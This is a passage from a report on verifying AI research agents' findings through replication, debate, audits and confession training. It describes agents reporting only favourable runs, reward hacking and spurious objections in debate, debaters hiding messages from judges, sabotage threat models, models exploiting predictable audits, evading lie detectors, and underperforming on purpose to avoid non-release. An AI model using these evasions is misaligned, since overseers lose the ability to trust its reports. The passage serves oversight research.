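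A failed replication is weak evidence against a result if the replicator is unreliable. The schedule that passed one honest test has a 64% chance that its effect is real. If a replicator that detects 80% of real effects gets a negative result, that chance falls to 27%. If the replicator detects only 40%, which is close to the best rate in *RECLAIM*, a negative result lowers the chance only to 53%. A positive result from the same replicator still raises it to 93%, provided that the replicator is independent and rarely passes a useless schedule. With agents at their current level, the engineer can learn a good deal from a successful replication but should investigate a failed one before drawing any conclusion.

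The same caution applies to *RECLAIM* itself, where an agent carried out the experiment faithfully in 76 attempts but did not reproduce the published number. Nobody had repeated the experiments by hand on the same machines, so the researchers could not tell whether the agent had made an error or random seeds and hardware had caused the difference. The original papers could also have been wrong.

### Testing an agent on a question that people have already answered

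People can also do the research first and then have an agent try the same question without seeing their answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* calls this a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central questions from two unpublished conference submissions. The answers were nowhere online, so the agent could not look them up. The submissions' authors, who had spent months on the questions, graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference.

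The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The second was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables of numbers has learned to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, and it had $3,000 for model use, GPU time and open internet access. The paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 (reject), and the one on tables scored 1 (strong reject).

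The agent handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and its initial hypotheses resembled the authors'. But it abandoned the ambitious ones after small tests, often on data it had written or picked by hand. On the personas question, it set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. When reviews were bad, it added caveats instead of trying something else. It finished with more than half its model budget unused and ignored instructions such as the page limit. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same failings.

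The agent's failures were mostly errors of judgement. The researchers found no sign that it had hidden or misrepresented experiments, and it tended to replace marketable claims with negative results. A rerun might well have confirmed every number, but the problem was what the agent concluded from them. In the paper on tables, it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't help, and decided that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap".

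In its final review, the agent's own AI reviewer had objected that six failed statistics don't show that none could work, which is essentially Nguyen's criticism. On the other paper, it criticized the hand-picked traits and questioned a measure that the human expert also thought might be circular. Across fifteen rounds of revision, these self-reviews never recommended acceptance. But they mixed the fatal objections with many minor ones, and the agent gave both kinds similar weight. The agent also gave too much weight to an outside AI tool's recommendations to accept early drafts.

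The reviewer may therefore be good at spotting bad research, or it may reject everything. Testing it on two bad papers can't show which is true, because a useful reviewer must also accept good ones.

Two cases also cannot establish how often agents fail. If an agent produced acceptable papers half the time, two rejections in a row would happen a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approaches. But the cases do show how an agent fails when nobody has defined success as a score, and the logs document this in enough detail for others to check. The failures of judgement appeared in both questions and with a second model, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one run.

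A company could use the same method on its own agents. The engineer's colleagues may have tested several schedules without publishing the results. If she gives an agent the question they tested and compares its paper with their results, she gets a rough idea of how often its findings hold up. She needs that figure for the calculation above, where the starting 10% was a guess. The comparison is fair only if the unpublished results were never in the agent's training data or files.

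### What replication costs

Replicating a single small result can be cheap. In *RECLAIM*, an attempt cost $12.21 on average, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66 because most attempts failed. Replicating a whole paper can cost far more. 机器之心 puts the median cost at about $8,900 for the papers in SAI's audit, with 17 papers above $100,000. Much of the difference probably comes from scope, since *RECLAIM* picked one inexpensive experiment per paper and capped its computing time.

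Agents can sometimes make an experiment faster to repeat. In 496 economics articles, Schwartz and colleagues' workflow cut the running time of a calculation to less than a tenth of the original, with similar or better accuracy. A faster calculation is also a partly independent check, since it uses a different method.

A training schedule for a frontier model offers no such shortcut. If the benefit appears only at full scale, checking it requires a full-scale run. The usual compromise is to replicate on small models. Hugging Face (2026), the AI platform that ran the ICML event, allowed this, giving two points for a full reproduction and one for a "toy" version at reduced scale. It also counted an experiment as full if the participant had swapped a commercial model for a comparable open one. That swap is sensible when the model isn't the subject of the research, but it would not be for the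 engineer's schedule, because the question there is whether the gain carries over to another model.

The overseer will probably have to choose which results to replicate. Picking them at random also gives the agent a reason to report the others honestly.

### Physical experiments and events that happen once

In a laboratory, rerunning the code usually means analysing the saved measurements again, which can catch an arithmetic error but not a contaminated sample or a badly calibrated instrument. Repeating the experiment with the same robot would also repeat any calibration error. Critics questioned the compound identifications made by A-Lab, a robotic system. If its software identified a compound in the same way a second time, they would have no reason to change their minds. Persuading them would take a different measurement technique or an outside specialist.

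Few automated laboratories and research systems build in independent repetition of their experiments. In their survey, Ding and colleagues found nine systems that run experiments, interpret them and choose the next one without a person. In seven, this loop amounted to mechanical reruns. The eighth system's developers claimed to have validated it but offered no outside confirmation. The ninth was externally validated but predates language-model agents.

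Some experiments can never be repeated. 程 reports that four of the papers in SAI's audit depended on AI models that have since gone offline. Observations from deployment often can't be repeated either. If an agent reports that users accepted more of its suggestions last week, nobody can recreate that week or the users' state of mind.

An overseer can still repeat part of the work. *RECLAIM* acknowledges that a new run of an agent will not follow the same path as the old one, so it releases the complete record of each run for anyone to grade again. Similarly, if the company has kept the raw data on users' reactions, a second analyst can check whether the agent counted correctly. This check can't show what caused the change or reveal events that the company never recorded.

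To test the cause, the engineer has to use the observation to predict something that hasn't happened yet. If the agent credits the gain in accepted suggestions to a new checkpoint, the company can randomly assign users to the old or the new one next month and compare them, provided it kept the old one. If an agent attributes a ten-minute rise in a river's pollution to a factory's night shift, a second sensor near the factory should record another rise on a later night. If it never does, the agent may still have been right about the first night, but the original reading remains the only evidence.

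## Using debate to judge findings the judge has not seen

The engineer can catch an agent that submits only its best run if she thinks to check the computing cluster's job list. But in a project with thousands of records, she may not know which one to open. A second AI agent could search for her, and debate gives that agent a reason to search hard. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to train systems more capable than themselves.

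### How a debate works

One system, the proposer, answers a question, and another, the critic, tries to convince the judge that the answer is wrong. Each turn narrows the dispute. The critic picks the step it rates as weakest, the proposer defends that step in more detail, and the critic attacks part of the defence. The debate stops when it reaches a claim small enough for the judge to check. The judge names a winner, and developers reward the winner and penalise the loser. One model can train in both roles by debating itself.

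In a debate, the judge has to settle only the last dispute, so she doesn't need to know the answer to the original question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a code change too long for a person to review in full. The critic says that one function returns a wrong value, the proposer traces the function, and the critic objects to a single library call. In the end they disagree only about which version of the library the company runs, and the judge can look that up.

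Debate is useful for training only if a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. The critic may have this advantage because it needs to show the judge only one flaw in a dishonest proposer's argument. If so, the proposer gets the most reward by giving answers it can defend at every step.

### A debate about the training schedule

Suppose the engineer asks whether the new schedule beats the baseline by 0.8 points. The agent, as proposer, submits a folder with one run that scored 70.8%. The critic, which can read the cluster's records, points out that the job list contains ten runs of the same length. The proposer replies that the other nine used an early, buggy version of the code.

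The critic then suggests that the engineer repeat the lowest of the nine runs, which scored 69.7%, using the code from the folder and the original random seed. The score should change if a bug had lowered it and the code was then corrected, and it should stay very close to 69.7% if the code never changed. She repeats this one run, gets 69.7%, and rules for the critic. A proposer that expects to face such a critic does better to report the average of all ten runs, 70.2%.

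Debate can help a judge find the decisive check, but it can't provide an observation that nobody has made. The debate led the engineer to one decisive run that she might never have thought of. It didn't tell her whether the schedule is any good, because ten runs are too few to confirm a gain of 0.2 points. If the agents went on to argue about a model a hundred times larger, they would have only theory and old results to draw on, and the engineer would learn only which of them argues better.

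### The judge as an algorithm

Complexity theory, the study of how much work a computation takes, can be used to study how much a limited judge can verify. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) imagine a procedure of T steps that would answer a yes-or-no question. At some steps the procedure consults an oracle, a black box that answers a smaller question in one step and usually stands for human judgement. The judge is an algorithm that lacks the time to run the procedure and can consult the oracle only a few times.

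In their simplest protocol, the proposer writes out every step and the critic names one it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, so she needs the same small number of oracle queries whether the procedure has a thousand steps or a million. She may also question separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate, which makes it harder for a dishonest debater to stay consistent. The researchers call this debate doubly efficient because an honest debater does only a little more work than the procedure, on the order of T log T steps for a procedure of T steps, and the judge does far less. Earlier theory had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power.

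Classic theorems show that a weak verifier can check the work of one powerful prover, but some of the most important ones fail when the computation consults a black box, or oracle. Having two debaters compete avoids this problem. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends single-prover methods to some computations with an oracle, so a second debater may not always be necessary.

Human judgements vary from person to person, so the 2023 paper also treats the oracle as random. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and the procedure is to collect the published trials, drop the flawed ones and average the rest. The proposer drops one trial and estimates that three quarters of people would agree that it is flawed. If the critic disputes this estimate, human raters judge the trial, and the proposer wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

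Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long procedure. The theorem therefore requires a Lipschitz condition, which limits how sensitive the final answer is to the oracle. If every oracle probability shifts by at most a given amount, the probability of the final answer can shift by at most K times that amount. K is small for an average over many trials, but it can be about 1,000 for a conclusion that fails if any one of 1,000 steps is wrong.

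The number of queries the judge makes grows with the square of K. With the constants in the paper's protocol, she would sample the disputed step about 20 million times even if K were 1. A tighter analysis might lower that figure, but for now the theorem shows only how the number of queries grows, not how many a judge would need in practice.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step is often impractical, so in recursive debate the proposer breaks its claim into parts, and the debate continues on just one of them. This saves work but allows obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

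In the standard example, a proposer claims that a number with several hundred digits is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, so one of these claims must be false. But to show which one, the critic would have to find a factor, and there is no publicly known way to do that efficiently on ordinary computers. It has to guess, so it probably picks the wrong range and loses. Arguments like this, with a flaw the critic cannot locate, also appeared in early experiments with debate.

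In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the prover breaks the claim into parts, and the critic, called the estimator, only assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover then picks an estimate it judges to be wrong and labels it too high or too low. The prover earns a reward proportional to the error, but only if it chose the right direction.

Suppose an argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. The part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that part into ten more and hides the flaw again, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw.

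This protection also lets an estimator defeat a true argument by doubting many of its parts a little. The protocol therefore works well only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the parts barely change the probability of the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, a few flawed studies won't reverse the majority. An argument that depends on all ten of its parts being true is more fragile, because ten small doubts can add up to a large one. The protocol tends to reject unstable arguments, which is safe but may mean rejecting a correct finding.

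An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects the error. The guarantee for an honest prover assumes that the prover can answer every subquestion its argument might lead to. The proof also requires splitting claims into very few parts at a time. Its bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. For ten parts, that factor is about a billion.

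*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the probabilities with a simpler rule. The critic either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks one part to dispute. Honesty is then the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for each question instead of on average. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same kind of argument if it treats human judgement as a black box.

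### When the judge's question is an experiment

In the 2023 paper, the oracle can represent data from the world, such as a sensor reading, as well as human judgement. None of these theory papers works through a debate in which each query is a new experiment, but their definitions suggest what would change.

In the theory, an honest debater uses what it learned in pretraining or in earlier debates to predict how people would answer an oracle query. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overestimate AI systems even for human judgements. The most important difference with experiments is that nobody can reliably predict a surprising result, so an honest proposer would have to run the experiment first. Debate would then reduce the number of experiments that the judge runs, but not the number that the agent runs.

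The rule that Li and colleagues propose could let a critic check a claim with far fewer reruns. Their example concerns published papers, but the same arithmetic applies to reruns. Suppose the agent tests its schedule in 99 settings, reports that it helped in 66, and concludes that it helps in most of them. If the conclusion is false, the schedule helps in at most 49 settings, so at least 17 of the 66 reported successes are wrong. A critic that reruns ten of the 66 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If the agent had reported 50 successes out of 99, a single error could overturn the conclusion, and the critic might have to rerun all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, the critic could instead win by pointing out how fragile the claim is.

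This assumes that a rerun gives a clear answer, but with new seeds it often won't. If the schedule's true average is 70.2% and the agent claims 70.8%, one new run will land closer to the agent's figure than to the true average about 27% of the time, assuming the baseline's standard deviation of 0.5 points. The debaters would need to agree in advance on how many runs to do and which result would settle the dispute.

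One advantage of a rerun over a human rater is that a persuasive debater cannot change its result. But reruns can still be consistently wrong, for instance because the test data are contaminated.

### Debaters who hold a text the judge cannot read

The published experiments closest to the engineer's situation used reading comprehension. The debaters could read a long passage, and the judge saw only a question about it and the possible answers. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept that answer.

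Early versions of debate with one or two short turns did not help judges. In later experiments, debate could beat consultancy, first with skilled human debaters and then with strong language models arguing before weaker judges, because the debaters brought out evidence from a passage the judge could not read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review these experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and note that the advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage. Some of the gain therefore seems to have come from finding evidence for the judge rather than from better reasoning about it.

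That is encouraging for the engineer, who also cannot see evidence that the debaters can. Her case is harder, though. Both debaters had the whole passage, which contained what they needed to settle the question, and nobody had reason to suspect that either of them had written it. But an agent's logs may be incomplete, and the agent itself often writes them.

### Debates in which nothing is hidden

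Elasky and colleagues tested debate where the judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic chose whether to agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

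They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. The table shows how many points debate added over the baseline.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
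| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The differences of 1.4 and −0.2 points are within the noise. The 14.0-point gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, but it remained significant. Replacing the critic with a second adviser did not close the gap on the two Qwen pairings where the researchers tried it, so the benefit came from having an opponent and not from extra computation.

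Debate helped where the critic could tell right from wrong solutions better than the judge could alone, and where the judge checked the critic's objections. In the three successful pairings, the judges did their own checking in 91% to 100% of the sampled debates that ended in a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, when it summarized the critic's opinion as if it were testimony. Because there were only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation of when debate helps as a hypothesis.

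In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as they did with the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. This suggests that the engineer could have just one independent critic read the agent's files once, then check its findings herself. She would lose most of the benefit if she accepted its objections without opening the job list.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tests whether debate can correct a judge who starts out wrong. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific developments, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. The experiment had five versions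 and 507 human participants, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic.

Accuracy rose significantly among people who judged a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but did not change significantly among people who heard a single adviser (51.3% to 48.8%). However, the debate group started lower, and the percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, small enough that the nine-point difference in final accuracy could be chance. Pooling several people's verdicts gave better results. When each person's vote was weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

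Carro and colleagues also ran more than 40 experiments with AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, narrowly missing statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When a panel of identical models discussed its verdict, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong view more often than judges in a wrong minority switched to the correct one.

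The debaters had no private evidence to hide from the judges, and most of the facts were probably in the models' training data. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information that the judge lacks, which fits the reading experiments. If they are right, their AI results may understate how much debate would help with new findings. The results are still a reason not to replace the engineer with a cheap model and assume that debate will make up the difference.

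### Training with debate

The studies so far measured verdicts, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) used debate to set the reward in training. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on hard mathematics problems as both proposer and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer received the share of votes in its favour as its reward, and the critic received the rest. In the baseline, the judge scored the solutions without a critic.

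The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge kept roughly its initial reliability for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on true answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the two. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers without true answers can't tell when to stop training.

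This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this kind of hacking unless developers restrict the players. They contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which answers improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A critic needs only a sentence to point out a job list with ten runs, but may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle flaw in an analysis.

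They also found that giving the proposer an extra turn compensated for a weaker judge. This does not contradict Elasky and colleagues, who measured how rebuttals affected verdicts, not training.

In all of these experiments, a passage, a problem statement or established knowledge settled the answer before the debate began. None of the experiments had debaters argue about a measurement that one of them had just made.

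### Correct verdicts that leave a false impression

Even a debate that always reaches the right verdict leaves the winner some freedom in choosing which evidence to present. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies this mathematically, without an experiment. In one example, the question is whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can use only true evidence to prove that it is, and choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

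They add such a hidden message to the random-oracle protocol above. At each step, the proposer shifts its estimate slightly up or down depending on the message. If the shift Δ is small enough, the proposer's chance of winning barely changes, but over T steps the judge's record of the debate reveals information that grows at least in proportion to Δ²T until the message is complete. With K equal to 1, the largest shift their theorem covers is about 0.0004, and Δ²T reaches 1 only after roughly six million steps, so the danger is greatest in very long debates. If the critic can challenge a consistent drift over many steps, as well as a single bad estimate, this strategy is almost certain to lose when the drift is large enough for the number of steps checked.

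The engineer's agent has a similar freedom. It could win a fair debate about whether its schedule beats the baseline, while picking true results that suggest the schedule would also work on larger models. She would have to make completeness a separate question, such as whether the paper leaves out a result that would change her decision.

### Shared errors, private knowledge and evidence nobody can show

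A critic can expose a false claim only if it can discover that the claim is false. Suppose the agent's test set overlaps with its training data. Both debaters see a score of 70.8% in the same logs, and neither disputes it. The critic has a reason to question the test set, but if it is a copy of the proposer, it may overlook the same problem. Goel and colleagues found that even different models increasingly make similar mistakes. Rerunning the same test would only reproduce the score. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle answers some questions incorrectly. In practice, the engineer could give the critic new test questions, as she would give them to a replicator.

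Sometimes only the proposer has the new knowledge. Two copies of a model share the same weights, but if one of them runs an experiment, the other does not see what appeared in its context. A critic without the records of the experiment can only point to gaps in the argument, and the debate becomes much like consultancy, which did not help the people in the study by Carro and colleagues. The obvious remedy is to give the critic full access to the records. Where no records exist, the judge can reject unsupported claims. This protects her from invented results, but she will also reject some true ones.

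In other cases the evidence exists, but the judge isn't allowed to see it or can't. An agent might rely on users' private conversations, or on an internal reasoning state that people can't read. Testers could store but not read the state that helped GPT-6 Astra with unfamiliar games. A trusted inspector could look at private data and report whether they support the claim, but the judge would then depend on the inspector. Some events can't be observed again. If an agent recorded a ten-minute rise in a river's pollution one night, nobody can go back and check. If the critic blames a faulty sensor, the debate can clarify which later observations would favour each side, but it can't settle which side is right.

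### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to prove before relying on this method. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The one in this paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

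The case rests on four claims: debate training has taught the agent to play the game about as well as it can, an agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers, its error rate stays low once it is in use, and the few remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm.

Continued training supports the claim that the error rate stays low. A deployed agent meets questions unlike those in its training, and a deceptive one might behave well only until training ends. The developers would therefore keep submitting the agent's answers and actions to debate and regularly retrain it on the verdicts, so that it never gains by being dishonest. They would check the final paper more strictly, debating it several times and using it only if it passes every time. If a false paper had a 30% chance of surviving one debate and the debates were independent, it would survive five about 0.2% of the time. But the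 debates would not be independent if they all relied on the same contaminated test set, and the false paper could then pass all five.

This arrangement suits acquired knowledge in one respect, because the reward also covers findings that did not exist when the initial training ended. However, the reward is only as good as the debates about those findings. Because people can't directly check many of the agent's answers, Buhl and colleagues compare them with the output of an imaginary process that explores every possible argument and asks a simulated human judge to settle each one. They hypothesize that this process would give mostly true answers, which a developer would have to argue for separately. That argument is weak where only an experiment can answer the question, because asking more judges doesn't help. To cover experimental findings, the case would have to let the judge order reruns.

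The claim about harm relies on a probability calculation. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one period, each with a 0.1% chance of being bad, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. The errors would not be independent if the agent saved its bad actions for a single project or if copies coordinated across periods. Buhl and colleagues also note that continued training may make the agent capable of doing the same damage with fewer actions.

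Several further assumptions have little support so far. One is that debaters do not avoid certain moves in training to keep developers from reinforcing them. For example, a critic might never mention one kind of flaw, so developers would have no verdicts that reward it for mentioning that flaw. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out and call it a major gap. They also need people's judgements to be free of large systematic errors, and a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments. They were relying on prover-estimator debate for the protocol, but it still requires arguments to be stable. They conclude that the case is not strong with current techniques.

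Training results from Kenton and colleagues have since given some support to the idea that debate can provide a better reward than a lone judge. But the researchers had to adjust the rules to keep the critic from hacking the judge, and a developer who trains continuously might have to readjust them as the agent improves. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly because they tend to justify a system after developers have built it, whereas engineers in established safety-critical industries use safety cases to manage hazards throughout a system's life.

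Continued training also weakens the protection that comes from resetting the data centre. The reset is meant to stop the agent from carrying plans from one period to the next, but if developers retrain the agent on what it did, the new weights may carry over something that the reset can't remove.

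## Training models to report truthfully when few reports can be checked

Reruns, debates and searches through the records take time, so the engineer can't apply them to every paper the agent writes. For most papers she has only the agent's own account, and she wants training to make that account truthful.

Training can reward the agent for reporting what its experiment showed, though it can't supply a fact that only an experiment can reveal. Suppose the engineer compares a hundred of the agent's papers with the computing cluster's job list and rewards the agent for each paper that mentions every run. She hopes the agent will learn to report truthfully and keep doing so when she can't check, for instance when it reports a sensor reading from a night that nobody can repeat.

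For that to work, the agent has to know where its account differs from its records. It also has to learn to report what it knows, not just to pass her checks.

### Random audits

If the engineer checks a random share r of the agent's claims, each false claim goes unchecked with probability 1 − r. The chance that ten false claims all go unchecked is (1 − r)¹⁰, which is about 11% if she checks one claim in five. This assumes that she selects each claim independently. If she checks one whole paper in five and the ten false claims are all in the same paper, the chance that they all go unchecked is 80%.

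Audits can also make lying unprofitable. Suppose that a false claim earns the agent an extra reward g if nobody detects it and costs it L if the audit does. On average the claim earns (1 − r)g − rL, which is negative when

r > g / (g + L).

At r = 0.2, the penalty must exceed four times the gain. Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earns more reward on average, so the inequality applies even if the agent never does the calculation.

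The inequality assumes that an audit catches every false claim it examines. If it catches only a share d of them, r × d replaces r. For example, Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested a simple search for the reported number, which accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers that an agent took from the wrong experiment, metric or run. For false claims of that kind, d is between 0.05 and 0.13. With one claim in five audited, the penalty would have to be roughly 40 to 100 times the gain. At d = 0.1, ten such claims would all go undetected 82% of the time.

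An audit can also punish honest reports. If it wrongly rejects a share f of true claims, the required share of audits rises to

g / (g + (1 − f)L),

even if it catches every false one. Agents that replicate papers often fail on sound results, so f could be as high as 0.6 if the engineer treats every failed replication as a lie. With a penalty of four times the gain, she would then have to audit 38% of claims instead of 20%. The agent might also learn to make claims too vague for anyone to test.

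Audits work worst when the agent can predict them. The engineer can routinely repeat experiments on small models but not on the largest ones. If the agent knows which experiments she is unlikely to repeat, r is effectively zero for the largest models, whatever share of claims she audits overall. Her audits could then find no errors even if every claim about the largest models were false. She can reduce this risk by choosing what to audit only after the agent has submitted its paper and by occasionally repeating an experiment on one of the largest models.

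A lie detector, a classifier that flags deceptive answers, could replace some of this work. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), from the research group FAR.AI, training a model against a lie detector can make it either honest or better at evading detection. The training reduced deception when the detector caught a high share of lies, when the model learned from answers collected in advance instead of its own attempts, and when a strong penalty kept the model close to its original behaviour.

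### Why perfect feedback cannot guarantee honesty

Suppose that the engineer's audits never err and the agent can't predict them. The agent may still learn the wrong lesson. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one the agent itself considers most probable,

argmax_y P_A(Y = y | o),

where Y is the quantity in question, o is what the agent has observed, and P_A is the agent's own probability. They contrast an honest agent with an evaluation simulator, which gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most probable.

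Their example is an agent that learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. If all her labels are right, a policy that predicts the truth and one that predicts her label earn the same reward. The two policies differ only on code with a bug too subtle for her to find, which never appears in training with a correct label.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour any agent over an equally capable one may produce the simulator even when all the feedback is correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a pattern the agent can learn, every sufficiently capable agent becomes a simulator.

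The first theorem shows that a good outcome can't be guaranteed, but not how likely the bad one is. Real training does favor some outcomes over others, since it starts from a pretrained model that may lean one way or the other. The second theorem implies that the engineer does better to train on a few checks she is sure of than on many with predictable errors. If she always overlooks discarded runs when the logs are long, a capable agent can learn to rely on that.

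### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a report separately from the work it covers. After the model answers, it is prompted for a second output, a confession, which lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, explains whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep its reward for the test and earn another by admitting that it cheated.

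Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn reward under these rules. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that the model has a 10% chance of solving it and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Faking then earns more reward on average. The confession grader may be just as easy to fool, but the model can usually prove that it cheated by showing how. An honest confession earns more reward than a false one as long as it convinces the grader more than half the time.

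An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this. The model had to write sentences with prescribed numbers of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length, and the grader became less able to spot failures. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

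OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of all cases, and about 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

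Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but it made the model significantly more likely to say it had failed an objective when it had misbehaved. Confessions got worse on one test, in which the model was told that developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it did so to stay below the limit.

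The training may not have made the model more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and OpenAI's researchers found no deliberate omissions in the confessions they analysed from before or after training. The gains may come from more thorough confessions, which would still help an overseer.

The grader doesn't need to know the right answer to the original task, so developers can use the method on research whose results nobody knows yet. But OpenAI found that almost all the violations the method missed came from confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Many errors in experiments are of this kind, such as when an agent doesn't notice that its test and training data overlap. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer developers' questions honestly but never mention a problem they didn't think to ask about.

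In the discussion under the post by Barak and colleagues, one reader objected that the argument applies only to misbehaviour that is easy to demonstrate. A model that has tampered with a measurement could confess to what a human would notice from the visible signals, and that confession would be as hard for the grader to check as the original work. In the reader's example, the grader would notice the tampering 0.1% of the time but misunderstand an honest explanation of it 5% of the time, so the model does better to confess a few trivial faults instead. Honesty would be the better strategy only if the penalty for a detected omission were more than 50 times the penalty for a misunderstood confession.

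Barak replied that the team was working on heavy penalties for omissions and on giving the grader more computing time than the model. He also argued that a model that can't predict the grader perfectly is safer telling the truth. One of the other readers thought that a pretrained model probably already contains an honest persona, which further training would only have to strengthen. But another pointed out that predicting what a person would say is a large part of what pretraining teaches, which favours the simulator.

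### Whether honesty carries over

The engineer needs honesty to carry over from the cases she checks to those she can't, and several experiments test how far it does. *Spilling the Beans* introduced self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to make occasional factual mistakes and then admit them when asked. Models trained on these simple questions also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives in agent tasks, which is encouraging because the two situations have little in common.

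The method also teaches the model to give wrong answers. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to remove this side effect by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes it had made itself, instead of wrong answers the researchers had supplied. On factual questions that the original model could answer, the version trained on supplied errors was wrong 48% of the time. The version trained on its own errors was wrong 11% of the time, which was close to the original model's rate.

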